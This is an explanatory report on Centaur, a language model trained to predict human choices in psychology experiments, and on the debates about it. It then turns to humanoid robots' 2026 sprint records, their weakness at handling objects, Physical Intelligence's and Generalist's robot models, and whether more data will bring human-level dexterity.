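Researchers have also compared models with human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far. They kept Llama's original weights fixed and trained a set of added weights equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

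The researchers measured success by the negative log-likelihood. For each choice, this is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives two options equal probability scores 0.69. The table gives the averages for Centaur, Llama without the extra training, and the models that psychologists designed for particular experiments.

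| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat those models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare the two. The gap in the third row is less impressive because the researchers had fitted the psychologists' model to a task with only two options. On the logic questions, Centaur improved on Llama but gave people's answers only about 19% probability.

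Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal values with human brain activity. In scans of 94 people making choices in the "two-step task", these values predicted the activity better than Llama's did. In a second dataset, of five people reading sentences, the extra training raised the correlation by only 0.007.

### What Centaur relies on

People often repeat their last choice, or alternate, so a model can predict much of their behaviour from these habits without information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur outperformed the psychologists' models even without a description of the task. The comparison also puts those models at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted them with one set of parameter values for all participants, whereas Centaur could infer each person's habits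 from their earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further and replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur did not follow the order and still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks they tried. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand instructions. However, Centaur is meant to predict a person's choices, and the person in the record did not always answer "J", so a sensible human asked to guess the next choice would have ignored the order too. Centaur also beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks when given only the sequence of past choices, which is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

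Centaur did worse in all these conditions than with the full text, so it must make some use of the rest of the text. Oh and Gobet tried to find out how much. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data, and one with only 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur at predicting new participants. They then kept each person's choices but replaced the details of what the person saw, and of the results, with generic placeholders. This erased 75.7% of what the models had learned, and they did worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain the success of these models, and probably can't explain Centaur's either.

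The small models did much worse on 18 experiments unlike those in their training. Only three of the 14 beat the best ordinary language model in the study, which was not trained on human choices. The researchers Oh and Gobet would trust such models only for the kinds of experiment used in their training.

### Running Centaur on its own

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave quite unlike a person when it makes all the choices itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested this with a game in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapping after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right in most rounds, because people rarely switch, but it may never switch when it plays alone.

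Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama but played it less convincingly. In some runs it kept choosing the old option after the swap. The player it had to match here was a simple computer model of learning, not a group of people. Namazova and colleagues also tried the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in the same task, 54.1 points against 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Both findings may be right, since different behaviour from round to round can produce similar totals.

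Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. *Science* (2025) reported complaints that it could recall far more digits and respond far faster than people can. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, say that simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. Psychologists have learned a lot about human memory from its failures, so a model that does not fail in the same ways probably remembers by a different mechanism.

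*Cross-Centaur* (2026), a newer project, sets a harder prediction task. A model must predict how a person will behave in one experiment from how they behaved in a different one. It can't do this well just by copying the person's previous choices in the experiment being predicted, because at the start it has not seen any.

### From prediction to mechanism

A language model and a brain may agree because both keep track of the text, even if they work differently inside. Similarly, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch agree almost perfectly because both keep time, though one has a swinging weight and the other a vibrating crystal. Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring similar inner workings from similar output the "ascription fallacy". They found that ordinary language models given some notes about the two-step task matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did, though they warn that the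 two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

If a high brain score survives controls for factors such as length and position, it shows only that the model's internal values contain information that also shapes activity in that part of the brain, in a form that a simple weighted sum can extract. This rules out models that discard the information, but it doesn't show how the model or the brain arrived at the information, or what each does with it next.

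Testing for a shared mechanism would require interventions, as it does with simulated flies. Researchers can remove a particular ability from a language model, such as keeping track of who "she" refers to, and see whether it stops predicting only those brain regions that seem to do the same job. Jia attempted a test of this general kind, but with predictions that were poor to begin with, it could not show much. Intervening in the brain as well would be better evidence, but doctors can rarely do this in people. For now, the claim that language models work partly as brains do is unproven, and the claim that the likeness is only superficial has not been proved either. (Neither would tell us how capable the models are.)

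A model that only predicts behaviour can still help researchers find an explanation for it. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used a language model to generate a rule, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. They then searched for choices that Centaur had predicted and this rule had missed, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule, which weighs the number of positive ratings against the reliability of the experts, fitted the data as well as Centaur. Unlike Centaur, the revised rule is short enough to write down, and psychologists can design an experiment that could prove it wrong.

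## What robots can and cannot do with their bodies

Robots are no longer clumsy at everything, though people often cite their clumsiness as evidence that human-like machines are far away. In August 2026, a humanoid robot (one with a torso, two arms and two legs) ran 100 metres faster than any person ever has. At the same event, other humanoids had trouble hammering a nail into a board.

### Records on the track

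At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra won the 100-metre final in 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). The same model had run 8.86 seconds the day before, a time that some later articles still give. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt* reports that robots also beat the human records at 400 and 1,500 metres. A year earlier, the fastest robot took 21.50 seconds to run the 100 metres, according to *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The best standing high jump rose from 0.96 to 3.40 metres over the same year.

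The robots competed under their own rules, so these times do not replace the human records. Several sprinters, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier just past the finish. Staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of them away on stretchers. Dipam Patel, a doctoral student at Purdue University, explains in Centrum.cz's *Překonal lidský rekord a vzápětí se rozbil* that the only goal is to cross the line, so it does not matter whether the robot then stops or falls to pieces. He would like robots to run the same race ten times in a row to show whether a fast time was luck.

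Some companies also bring a different robot for each kind of event. In April 2026 a robot called Lightning ran a half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record. According to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), it has huge hip and knee motors and small, light arms, a build that suits running but is poor for housework. Only 38% of the entries in that race ran autonomously, and people steered the rest by remote control.

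The slowest result at the Games, in the 4 × 100 metre relay, may be the most informative. Four robots running at record pace would finish in about 35 seconds. The winning team took 4 minutes and 11 seconds, and no other team completed the race and reached the final. A team member told Global Times that handing over the baton was one of the biggest challenges. The robots also had to avoid colliding on a track 2.1 metres wide.

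### Learning to run in a simulator

Engineers usually teach robots to run by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, used this method on a two-legged robot called Cassie, which ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021. He thinks that it probably underlies the newer racing robots too. In outline, it works like this:

1. Engineers build a virtual copy of the robot, with the right masses, joints and motors, and put it on a virtual floor.
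2. A policy reads the robot's posture and speed many times a second and chooses the next movement of every joint.
3. The program scores the result. It might add points for forward speed and subtract them for falling over.
4. An algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring movements more likely, and the virtual robot tries again.
5. When the scores are good enough, engineers copy the policy to the real machine.

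A simulated robot can practise thousands of times faster than a real one, and its falls damage no hardware. It can also learn to run without being shown how. One humanoid that won a 400-metre race in Beijing held its arms high, almost in front of its face, a style its developers say it developed through reinforcement learning in simulation.

The method needs an accurate simulator, which is fairly easy to build for running. The manufacturer knows the weight and shape of the robot's parts, and the robot touches only the ground. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, says "the floor doesn't do anything." If the engineers are unsure how slippery the track will be, they can train the policy on a range of friction values.

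Dance routines and backflips are similar to sprints. Karen Liu, a computer scientist at Stanford University, says that a robot can perform a sprint or a backflip by following a preset trajectory, with the force at each joint fixed for every thousandth of a second. Her remarks appear in *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Nature Portfolio, the publisher of *Nature*. A real robot still has to correct its balance as it moves, but nothing on an empty track forces it to change its planned movements.

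### Objects that bend, slip and break

*Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) uses laundry to explain why handling objects is much harder for robots than running. When a robot picks up one corner of a T-shirt, the rest of the shirt moves too. A sleeve may be inside out or trapped under another garment, and the fabric may slip as the robot lifts it. A towel can lie crumpled in countless ways, compared with the six sides on which a wooden block can rest.

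To practise folding in a simulator, a robot would need a virtual shirt that stretches, drags and bunches up like a real one. If the virtual cotton is slightly too stiff, the robot may learn a flick of the wrist that works only on stiff cotton. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* describes this "reality gap" and lists friction, squishy materials and lighting among its causes. Engineers who have simulated cotton accurately would still have to model a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water, which all respond differently to a grip.

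Robots also struggle to apply enough force with tools. Liu thinks this is difficult with a hammer because the handle offers little surface for a robot's hand to hold. At the Games, robots sometimes failed to drive a nail into a board even when a team member wearing special gloves controlled every movement. A person was doing the thinking, so these failures cannot be due to a lack of machine intelligence. Either the hands were too weak or badly shaped, or the operator could not feel enough through the gloves.

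A robot's clumsiness can come from its body or from its control, depending on the job. In lighter work, the problem can be control. In 2024 Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks to guests at a party, apparently with people controlling them remotely. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, infers that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software was not.

Ball games are harder for robots than running but easier than housework. A humanoid at the Games played an exhibition match of table tennis against an Olympic champion. Another played tennis against a person and coped with shots it could not have known in advance, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. The robot has to react quickly, but a ball is far easier to simulate than a sock because it touches the racket only for an instant and keeps its shape well enough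 for a few equations to predict its flight. Neither account gives a score, so these matches don't establish that humanoids can rival champions with a racket. Sprinting remains the sport in which robots most clearly match or beat skilled people.

### Copying a human operator

Because simulators model objects poorly, developers mostly train manipulation on real robots, with people demonstrating the task by teleoperation. Holson describes the usual method, as of September 2025, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. An operator may hold and move one robot while an identical one copies it, or may wear a virtual reality headset and use hand controllers. The operator repeats a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times while the system records the camera footage and the robot's movements.

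An artificial neural network then learns to predict the operator's movements. If oₜ stands for the camera images and joint positions at one moment, aₜ for the operator's next movement, and π(oₜ) for the movement the policy proposes, the simplest version of the training makes this error as small as possible:

error = average of (π(oₜ) − aₜ)² over all recorded moments

If the operators gripped a sleeve from the left half the time and from the right the other half, a robot trained to copy them with the smallest average error would aim for the middle and might miss both edges. Developers therefore often use more complex methods that can represent several good movements.

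This kind of training works well for messy tasks that don't require much precision. Folding a towel, for example, takes little force, and a robot can do it with hands that only open and close. Holson guessed from videos that such systems were accurate to about one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding a towel but not for using a key. The policy is also limited by its operator, who usually can't feel what the robot is touching and finds it hard to control each finger.

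A copied policy can also fail to recover from mistakes. Operators who know the task seldom make serious mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to correct them. If the robot drops a sleeve in a way that nobody recorded, the policy has to produce a movement for a situation outside its training.

### What a vision-language-action model adds

A policy trained only on recordings of towels would have to learn everything about towels from those recordings. Developers build a vision-language-action model by taking a model that has already learned from text and images and training it further to produce robot movements. It can then turn a camera image and an instruction such as "wipe the counter" into motor commands. Before it is trained on any recording of someone making tea, it already has usable information about what a teapot looks like and what people do with one.

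The start-up Physical Intelligence adds a stage of training on a wide variety of tasks and several kinds of robot. Its developers can then fine-tune the model (train it a little more) on a few hours of recordings of a new task. For *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company tested how much the added stage contributes by fine-tuning a standard vision-language model, trained on images and text but not on robot data, on a set of household tasks. That model completed none of them and got 9% of the way through on average. The company's π0.6 model, which had the robot training, succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through on average.

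General knowledge about the world was therefore not enough to control the robot's hands. An experiment with an earlier model, π0.5, supports this. Physical Intelligence left out parts of the training data and measured how often the model followed instructions on material similar to what it had seen. The full model and a version trained without web images and text both followed 86% of the instructions. Without data from other kinds of robot, the rate fell to 74%, and without data from fixed robots in many different homes, it fell to 66%. Web data ought to help more with unfamiliar objects, which these figures do not cover.

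### Holson's fifteen challenges

Benjie Holson, a roboticist formerly at Google X and now at OpenAI, was disappointed by the first Robot Games in 2025. He thought people would rather have robots that do chores. That September he proposed fifteen household tasks, demonstrated them, and offered a medal to the first team to complete each one. The robot had to work autonomously and could take up to ten times as long as he did. Entrants had to submit an uncut video at normal speed as proof.

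Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence announced results for most of the list in December 2025. The table shows where the challenges stood when he published a second set in January 2026.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics, in 18 seconds | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
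| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange: only with a tool, which the rules forbid |
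| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Wash peanut butter off the hand: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence therefore completed ten tasks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits it with eleven, probably because it includes the orange, which the company itself does not count. In Holson's version of the key task, someone drops the keys into the robot's hand and it must turn them the right way round without putting them down, but the company's robot picked its key up from a table. The dress shirt was impossible because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve.

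The 52% success rate comes from the company's own page. If every successful attempt counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts must have got about 42% of the way on average, because 0.52 × 100 + 0.48 × 42 ≈ 72. The robot often started a task well and then got stuck. One good video is enough to win a medal, but few people would want a household robot that fails to finish its chores about half the time.

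Understanding AI reports that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, and that it learned to turn the sock from 176 successful examples. Neither figure is on the company's page, but the company does say that the sock took about eight hours of data, or less than three minutes per example. Most other tasks needed under nine hours. This is little practice for a robot, though a person who already knows how to use their hands needs hardly any.

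In April 2026 a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, claimed to have gone further. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), its robot peeled an orange without a tool, was 25% quicker at the key task than Physical Intelligence's, and learned the sock task from 32% fewer examples. The company's figures are plausible, given how fast the earlier records fell, but they would be more convincing if Holson or another outsider had checked them.

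### The January 2026 challenges

Holson's second list, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, includes making a bed, separating an egg yolk from the white, opening a granola bar, sorting a hand of cards and helping a person carry a coffee table through a door. In early September 2026, more than seven months after he published the list, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the fifteen new tasks.

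Several of the new tasks can't be done slowly, which removes an advantage robots had on the first list. A robot could take ten minutes to make a sandwich, but catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail and throwing a yo-yo all require speed. Holson describes current robots as having a three-year-old's dexterity and a computer's patience. He also made the cleaning task stricter after readers complained that robots were waving a sponge about without getting anything clean. The robot must now wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

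The Games in August had events that resembled some of these tasks, such as making beds and hammering nails. The organisers allowed remote control but gave higher scores to robots that worked alone. A remote-controlled robot that drove in a nail would not earn Holson's medal, which requires autonomy and a nail head flush with the wood.

Seven months without a solution is not long, and companies may have had little reason to spend time on yo-yos. Robots completed the first list in about three months because its tasks suited an existing method. If the second list remains unsolved for years, that would suggest that the method has reached a limit.

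### New homes, new machines and paying customers

Most demonstrations take place where the robot trained, or somewhere very similar. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's policies might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He thinks each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data.

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, which could clean up kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though the company called it "far from perfect". A year later, the company's *π0.7* (2026) described the first signs of a model recombining skills from different tasks to do new ones, such as operating unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The company also used the model to make a two-armed industrial robot fold T-shirts, although nobody had recorded that robot folding anything. It succeeded 80% of the time, about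 as often as experienced teleoperators trying the task on that robot for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization*.

Fung points out that a skill does not transfer from one robot to another the way an app does, because robots differ in their joints, cameras and balance. The T-shirt result weakens this objection but does not remove it, because both machines had two arms and neither had to balance on legs. The comparison with humans also favors the robots, since the human operators were folding through an unfamiliar machine rather than with their own hands.

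The new model is sensitive to how people phrase their requests. In an early test with an air fryer, it succeeded 5% of the time, but the rate rose to 95% after a researcher spent half an hour improving the explanation, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The model evidently already had most of the necessary skill. But a customer with a new air fryer would not know which words to use, so a fair test of generalization would finalize the instructions beforehand.

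Robots are also doing some paid work. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that a laundry robot at a cleaning business ran autonomously 92% of the time and that a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour, or about one every 22 seconds (RoboHorizon, *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials*, 2026). If the laundry robot needed a person for the other 8% of the time, someone had to help it for nearly five minutes of each hour. In customers' warehouses, people take over when the model makes a mistake, and Physical Intelligence presents their corrections as training data for the next version.

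Understanding AI gives a first-hand account of a Galbot robot working in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse in May 2026. The robot took boxes off a shelf and put them down a chute. Each box took about 40 seconds, though the company said newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot had to retrain the robot for each new product, whereas a human worker could pick up a different box without any training.

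A robot can justify its cost under such conditions if the job is repetitive enough and help is close by. Homes are harder, partly because things move around and partly because a humanoid falls over if it loses power. Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base for this reason. Jonathan Hurst's company, Agility Robotics, has spent much of the past two years getting one humanoid to work safely in warehouses.

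### Long tasks and compounded errors

The tasks in the best demonstrations take a person a few minutes at most. Assembling kitchen cabinets takes hours and would require a robot to keep track of what it had already done. A robot that reacts only to the current camera image cannot detect whether it has already salted a soup, because salted and unsalted soup look the same.

In March 2026 Physical Intelligence presented a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. It compresses earlier observations into text, and Understanding AI puts its limit at about 15 minutes. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, is not worried by such limits. He thinks robotics companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and expects developers of general-purpose AI to supply the long-term planning. This division of labour is difficult because people often change their plans when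 they notice something while working. A fitter who finds a crooked wall will hang the cabinets differently. In a robot, a separate planning model would need to receive this information from the model that controls the hands.

Even with a perfect memory and a perfect plan, small failure rates add up. Suppose a task has n steps, and the robot completes each with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went. If one failure ruins the task, then:

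chance of finishing = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The table shows how quickly this chance changes.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

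To finish a 100-step task nine times out of ten, a robot can fail at only about one step in a thousand. Physical Intelligence's 52% success rate was for whole short tasks. If a robot had a 52% chance each of making a sandwich, washing a pan and wiping the counter, it would complete all three about 14% of the time.

The formula is too pessimistic because a failed step doesn't always ruin the task. People often drop things and pick them up again. If a robot with 99% success per step noticed and corrected nine out of ten of its failures, its effective success rate would be 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999 per step. Its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%, the same improvement as if it made a tenth as many mistakes.

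Recovery is also the hardest skill for robots, Roberts argues in *Beyond Spectacle*, an article about the 2026 Games. A robot must recognise that something has gone wrong and then work out what to do. Many of the failures in Beijing began with a trivial problem, such as a cable lying at the wrong angle or an object slightly out of reach. Recordings of smooth demonstrations contain few such problems, but robots can also learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence has used reinforcement learning on real robots to improve success rates and speed. It reports that π0.7 now folds laundry, makes espresso and builds boxes as well as the specialised models it trained this way.

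Holson used to think that useful home robots were at least 15 years away, but he lowered his estimate to at least six after seeing the results of his first challenge. He did not go lower because a robot that succeeds in a video can still be years from becoming a product. He points out that Waymo's self-driving cars were on the road in 2009, but he could not buy a ride in one until 2024.

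## Whether more training data will give robots human dexterity

Robots that learn from recordings can fold shirts and pack boxes, but they are still far from doing everything human hands can do. Companies that train robot models expect more data to close most of that gap. Sceptics reply that the companies are recording the wrong kind of data, or that collecting enough of it will take far too long. A company that solves one of these problems could still fail because of the other.

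### Speech, pictures and text

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, says robots are being trained on the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that current humanoids will not learn to use their hands as skillfully as humans do, however much investors spend on training them.

He starts with the reasoning he thinks the companies have followed. In end-to-end learning, a network learns every step from input to output, with as little as possible designed by hand. This approach beat older methods at transcribing speech, labelling images and producing text. Engineers might therefore hope that a network shown enough examples of people using their hands would learn dexterity.

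Brooks objects that none of the three successes started from raw input. A speech program, for example, typically samples the sound 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that help identify consonants, cuts the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs.

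For images, software first arranges the camera's stream of numbers into a grid, so that neighbouring points stay neighbours. A convolutional network then applies the same small pattern detectors all over the grid, which lets it recognise a cat anywhere in the picture. Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed an early version, took the idea from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models start with writing, which people invented to store and send language. Software splits English text into pieces called tokens, drawn from a list of about 50,000. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, turned each token into 12,288 numbers before the rest of the network processed it.

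Engineers can play a compressed recording of speech to a listener to check whether it still contains the information needed to understand the words. They cannot run the same check on touch, because they have no good way to record what a hand feels and replay it to someone else.

Future successes may not need the same preparation as the three past ones. A newer kind of image model, the vision transformer, cuts a picture into patches and learns from data much of what a convolutional network has built in. Robots might likewise manage with crude touch signals and a very large dataset. But they would still need some record of contact, and Brooks's more practical complaint is that the leading humanoid companies are not collecting one.

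When he wrote, the humanoid maker Figure had just announced that it would train robots on first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla had moved its Optimus programme from motion-capture suits and teleoperation to video recorded by workers, who wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts or picked things up. Such video can show where each finger is, but a firm grip on a glass may look the same as one that is about to slip. Teleoperation has a similar weakness, since the operator usually feels little of what the robot is touching.

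Brooks also doubts that the companies are teaching robots the right thing. A typical policy maps what the robot senses now to what it should do now. He suspects that people follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust it along the way, so a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. Newer models partly address this. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, for example, has a separate high-level policy that chooses the next subtask, such as opening the fridge, and the system generates a picture of what the scene should look like afterwards. Its plans therefore rely on vision, which leaves Brooks's point about touch unanswered.

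### What fingertips contribute

As evidence, Brooks cites two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She fails several times to pick up a match, drops one on the table and cannot retrieve it, and fumbles to turn another the right way round. She eventually lights one, but takes about four times as long.

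She had lost only a small part of her sense of touch. She could still feel with the rest of her hand, and her muscles and tendons still registered stretch and force. But the fingertips are unusually sensitive. A 1979 review estimated that the hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light mechanical pressure, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. The five fingertips would then have nearly a third of them.

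The touch receptors in the human hand come in four types, which differ in how quickly they adapt to steady pressure and in how large an area of skin they cover. Some respond to gentle indentation, which reveals shape and texture. Others detect the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slide, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. A single pressure reading from a robot's finger contains far less information than these receptors provide.

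The match test is only one demonstration with one person, who had spent her life learning to use her hands with working fingertips. As a reader of the essay commented, losing a sense suddenly is different from learning without it. The reader suggested that robots could use other signals, such as ultrasound or infrared. Brooks replied that he did not object to such sensors and was arguing only that ordinary cameras would not be enough.

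Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks accepted that she has become remarkably independent, but said her dexterity is very different from other people's and far from what manual jobs require. He gave the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and recognising objects he cannot see. A camera on a robot's head would be useless for this, but a camera on its hand, or a different way of emptying the bag, might work.

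A third commenter pointed out that sceptics had once expected language models to fail for a similar reason, because they learned from words without experiencing the things words refer to. This is perhaps the best reply to Brooks. Text turned out to contain much more about the world than many researchers had expected, and video might also contain more about force than expected. For example, it can show a cloth stretching when someone pulls it or a sponge flattening under a hand. The analogy is weaker for hard objects, which can look the same under very different forces.

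### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, questions whether robots can get enough training data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset he knew of that combined video with a robot's movements held about one year of data, which many robots and operators had collected together in less than a year. At that rate, he calculates, robots would need 100,000 years to collect a dataset as large as a chatbot's.

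The first figure is easy to check roughly. At 250 words a minute, day and night, reading the 11 trillion or so words behind Meta's Llama 3.1 models would take:

11 trillion words ÷ 250 words per minute = 44 billion minutes, or about 84,000 years

This covers only text, and the answer changes with the model and the reading speed, but it is close to Goldberg's estimate. Since his years run around the clock, 100,000 of them contain:

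100,000 years × 8,760 hours = 876 million hours

The other half of his calculation quickly became outdated. According to Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the start-up had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recorded manipulation in November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 it had over half a million hours (about 57 years). The table shows how long it would take to reach 876 million hours under different assumptions. All rows except the first start from half a million hours.

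| Rate of collection | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year, as Goldberg assumed | 100,000 years |
| A constant 10,000 hours a week | About 1,700 years |
| 10,000 hours a week in the first year, doubling every year | About 11 years |
| 10,000 hours a week in the first year, growing tenfold every year | Just over 4 years |

The waiting time depends almost entirely on how fast collection grows, which nobody can predict from a single company's first few months. Growth would also be expensive, since recording 876 million hours in one year would take about 440,000 people working 2,000 hours each. A notice for a seminar at MIT (2025) presents Goldberg's gap as a factor of 100,000 between the data for the two kinds of model. This is a safer way to describe the gap because it does not imply when the gap will close.

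Goldberg might not count Generalist's hours, because his definition requires a robot's motion commands and Generalist collects most of its data from people wearing inexpensive devices. The company says it trained the base version of its April model without any robot data, then added about an hour of robot data for each task. If people's movements can substitute for a robot's, data becomes much easier to collect, because a company can record cooks and warehouse workers without first building thousands of robots.

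Other sources of data have drawbacks. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would fill only a third of the gap, and most of it does not show anyone handling objects. Recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is also very hard. Simulated data is plentiful, but an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots as they work. Machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. They still drop a package a few times an hour and need human help. They became useful early because their engineers combined learning with older methods based on geometry and physics, an approach Goldberg recommends for getting robots into service. But sorting packages teaches a robot little about cooking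 or laundry, so a much smaller and more varied collection of data may be more useful to a general-purpose robot.

His estimate also assumes that robots need as much data as language models do, and nobody has shown this. An 18-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 105,000 hours of experience. Generalist already has almost five times that, and its robots are not close to an 18-year-old's dexterity. People may learn more efficiently, but they also feel everything they touch, so the comparison gives some support to Brooks's suspicion that the type of data matters more than the amount.

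### Robot models that improve with data

Companies that build robot models argue that performance is improving predictably as they add data, much as it did with language models, and that it makes little sense to declare a limit while performance is still improving. They do not claim that their robots have matched the dexterity of human hands.

Generalist tested this in November 2025 by training copies of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of data and then training each copy further on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. More pretraining, the broad first stage of training, improved the results on all 16. The company fitted the errors to a formula:

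L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the model's error in predicting the next movement, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants for a particular set of tasks. The error falls predictably as the data grows, but α determines how much more data a given improvement needs. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would reduce the error by 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data. If α were 0.3, halving the error would take about ten times as much.

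Prediction error also measures success only indirectly. A policy can predict nearly every movement well and still drop a cup at the one moment when precision matters. Generalist therefore also tested the models on robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were watching, and found that more pretraining raised success rates. Its best results, up to 99% in some cases, required more than 550 hours of task-specific recordings.

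The company's next model, GEN-1, reached similar rates with about an hour of robot data per task. The table gives the success rates that Generalist measured in April 2026. The first column of results is for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
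| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the best evidence for the value of data, because only one of those two models had pretraining. These figures don't show how much extra data contributed to the rise to 99%, because Generalist also gave GEN-1 more computing power, improved its algorithms and added reinforcement learning.

Generalist also filmed long runs without human help, in which robots folded 86 T-shirts, packed more than 100 phones and packed over 1,800 blocks. These runs are impressive, but the shorter ones don't establish a 99% success rate. A robot that succeeds 97% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. Only the block-packing run is long enough to suggest a rate well above 99%, and packing blocks is probably one of the easiest tasks. The company acknowledges that some tasks did not reach 99%, and that some jobs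 would need an even higher rate.

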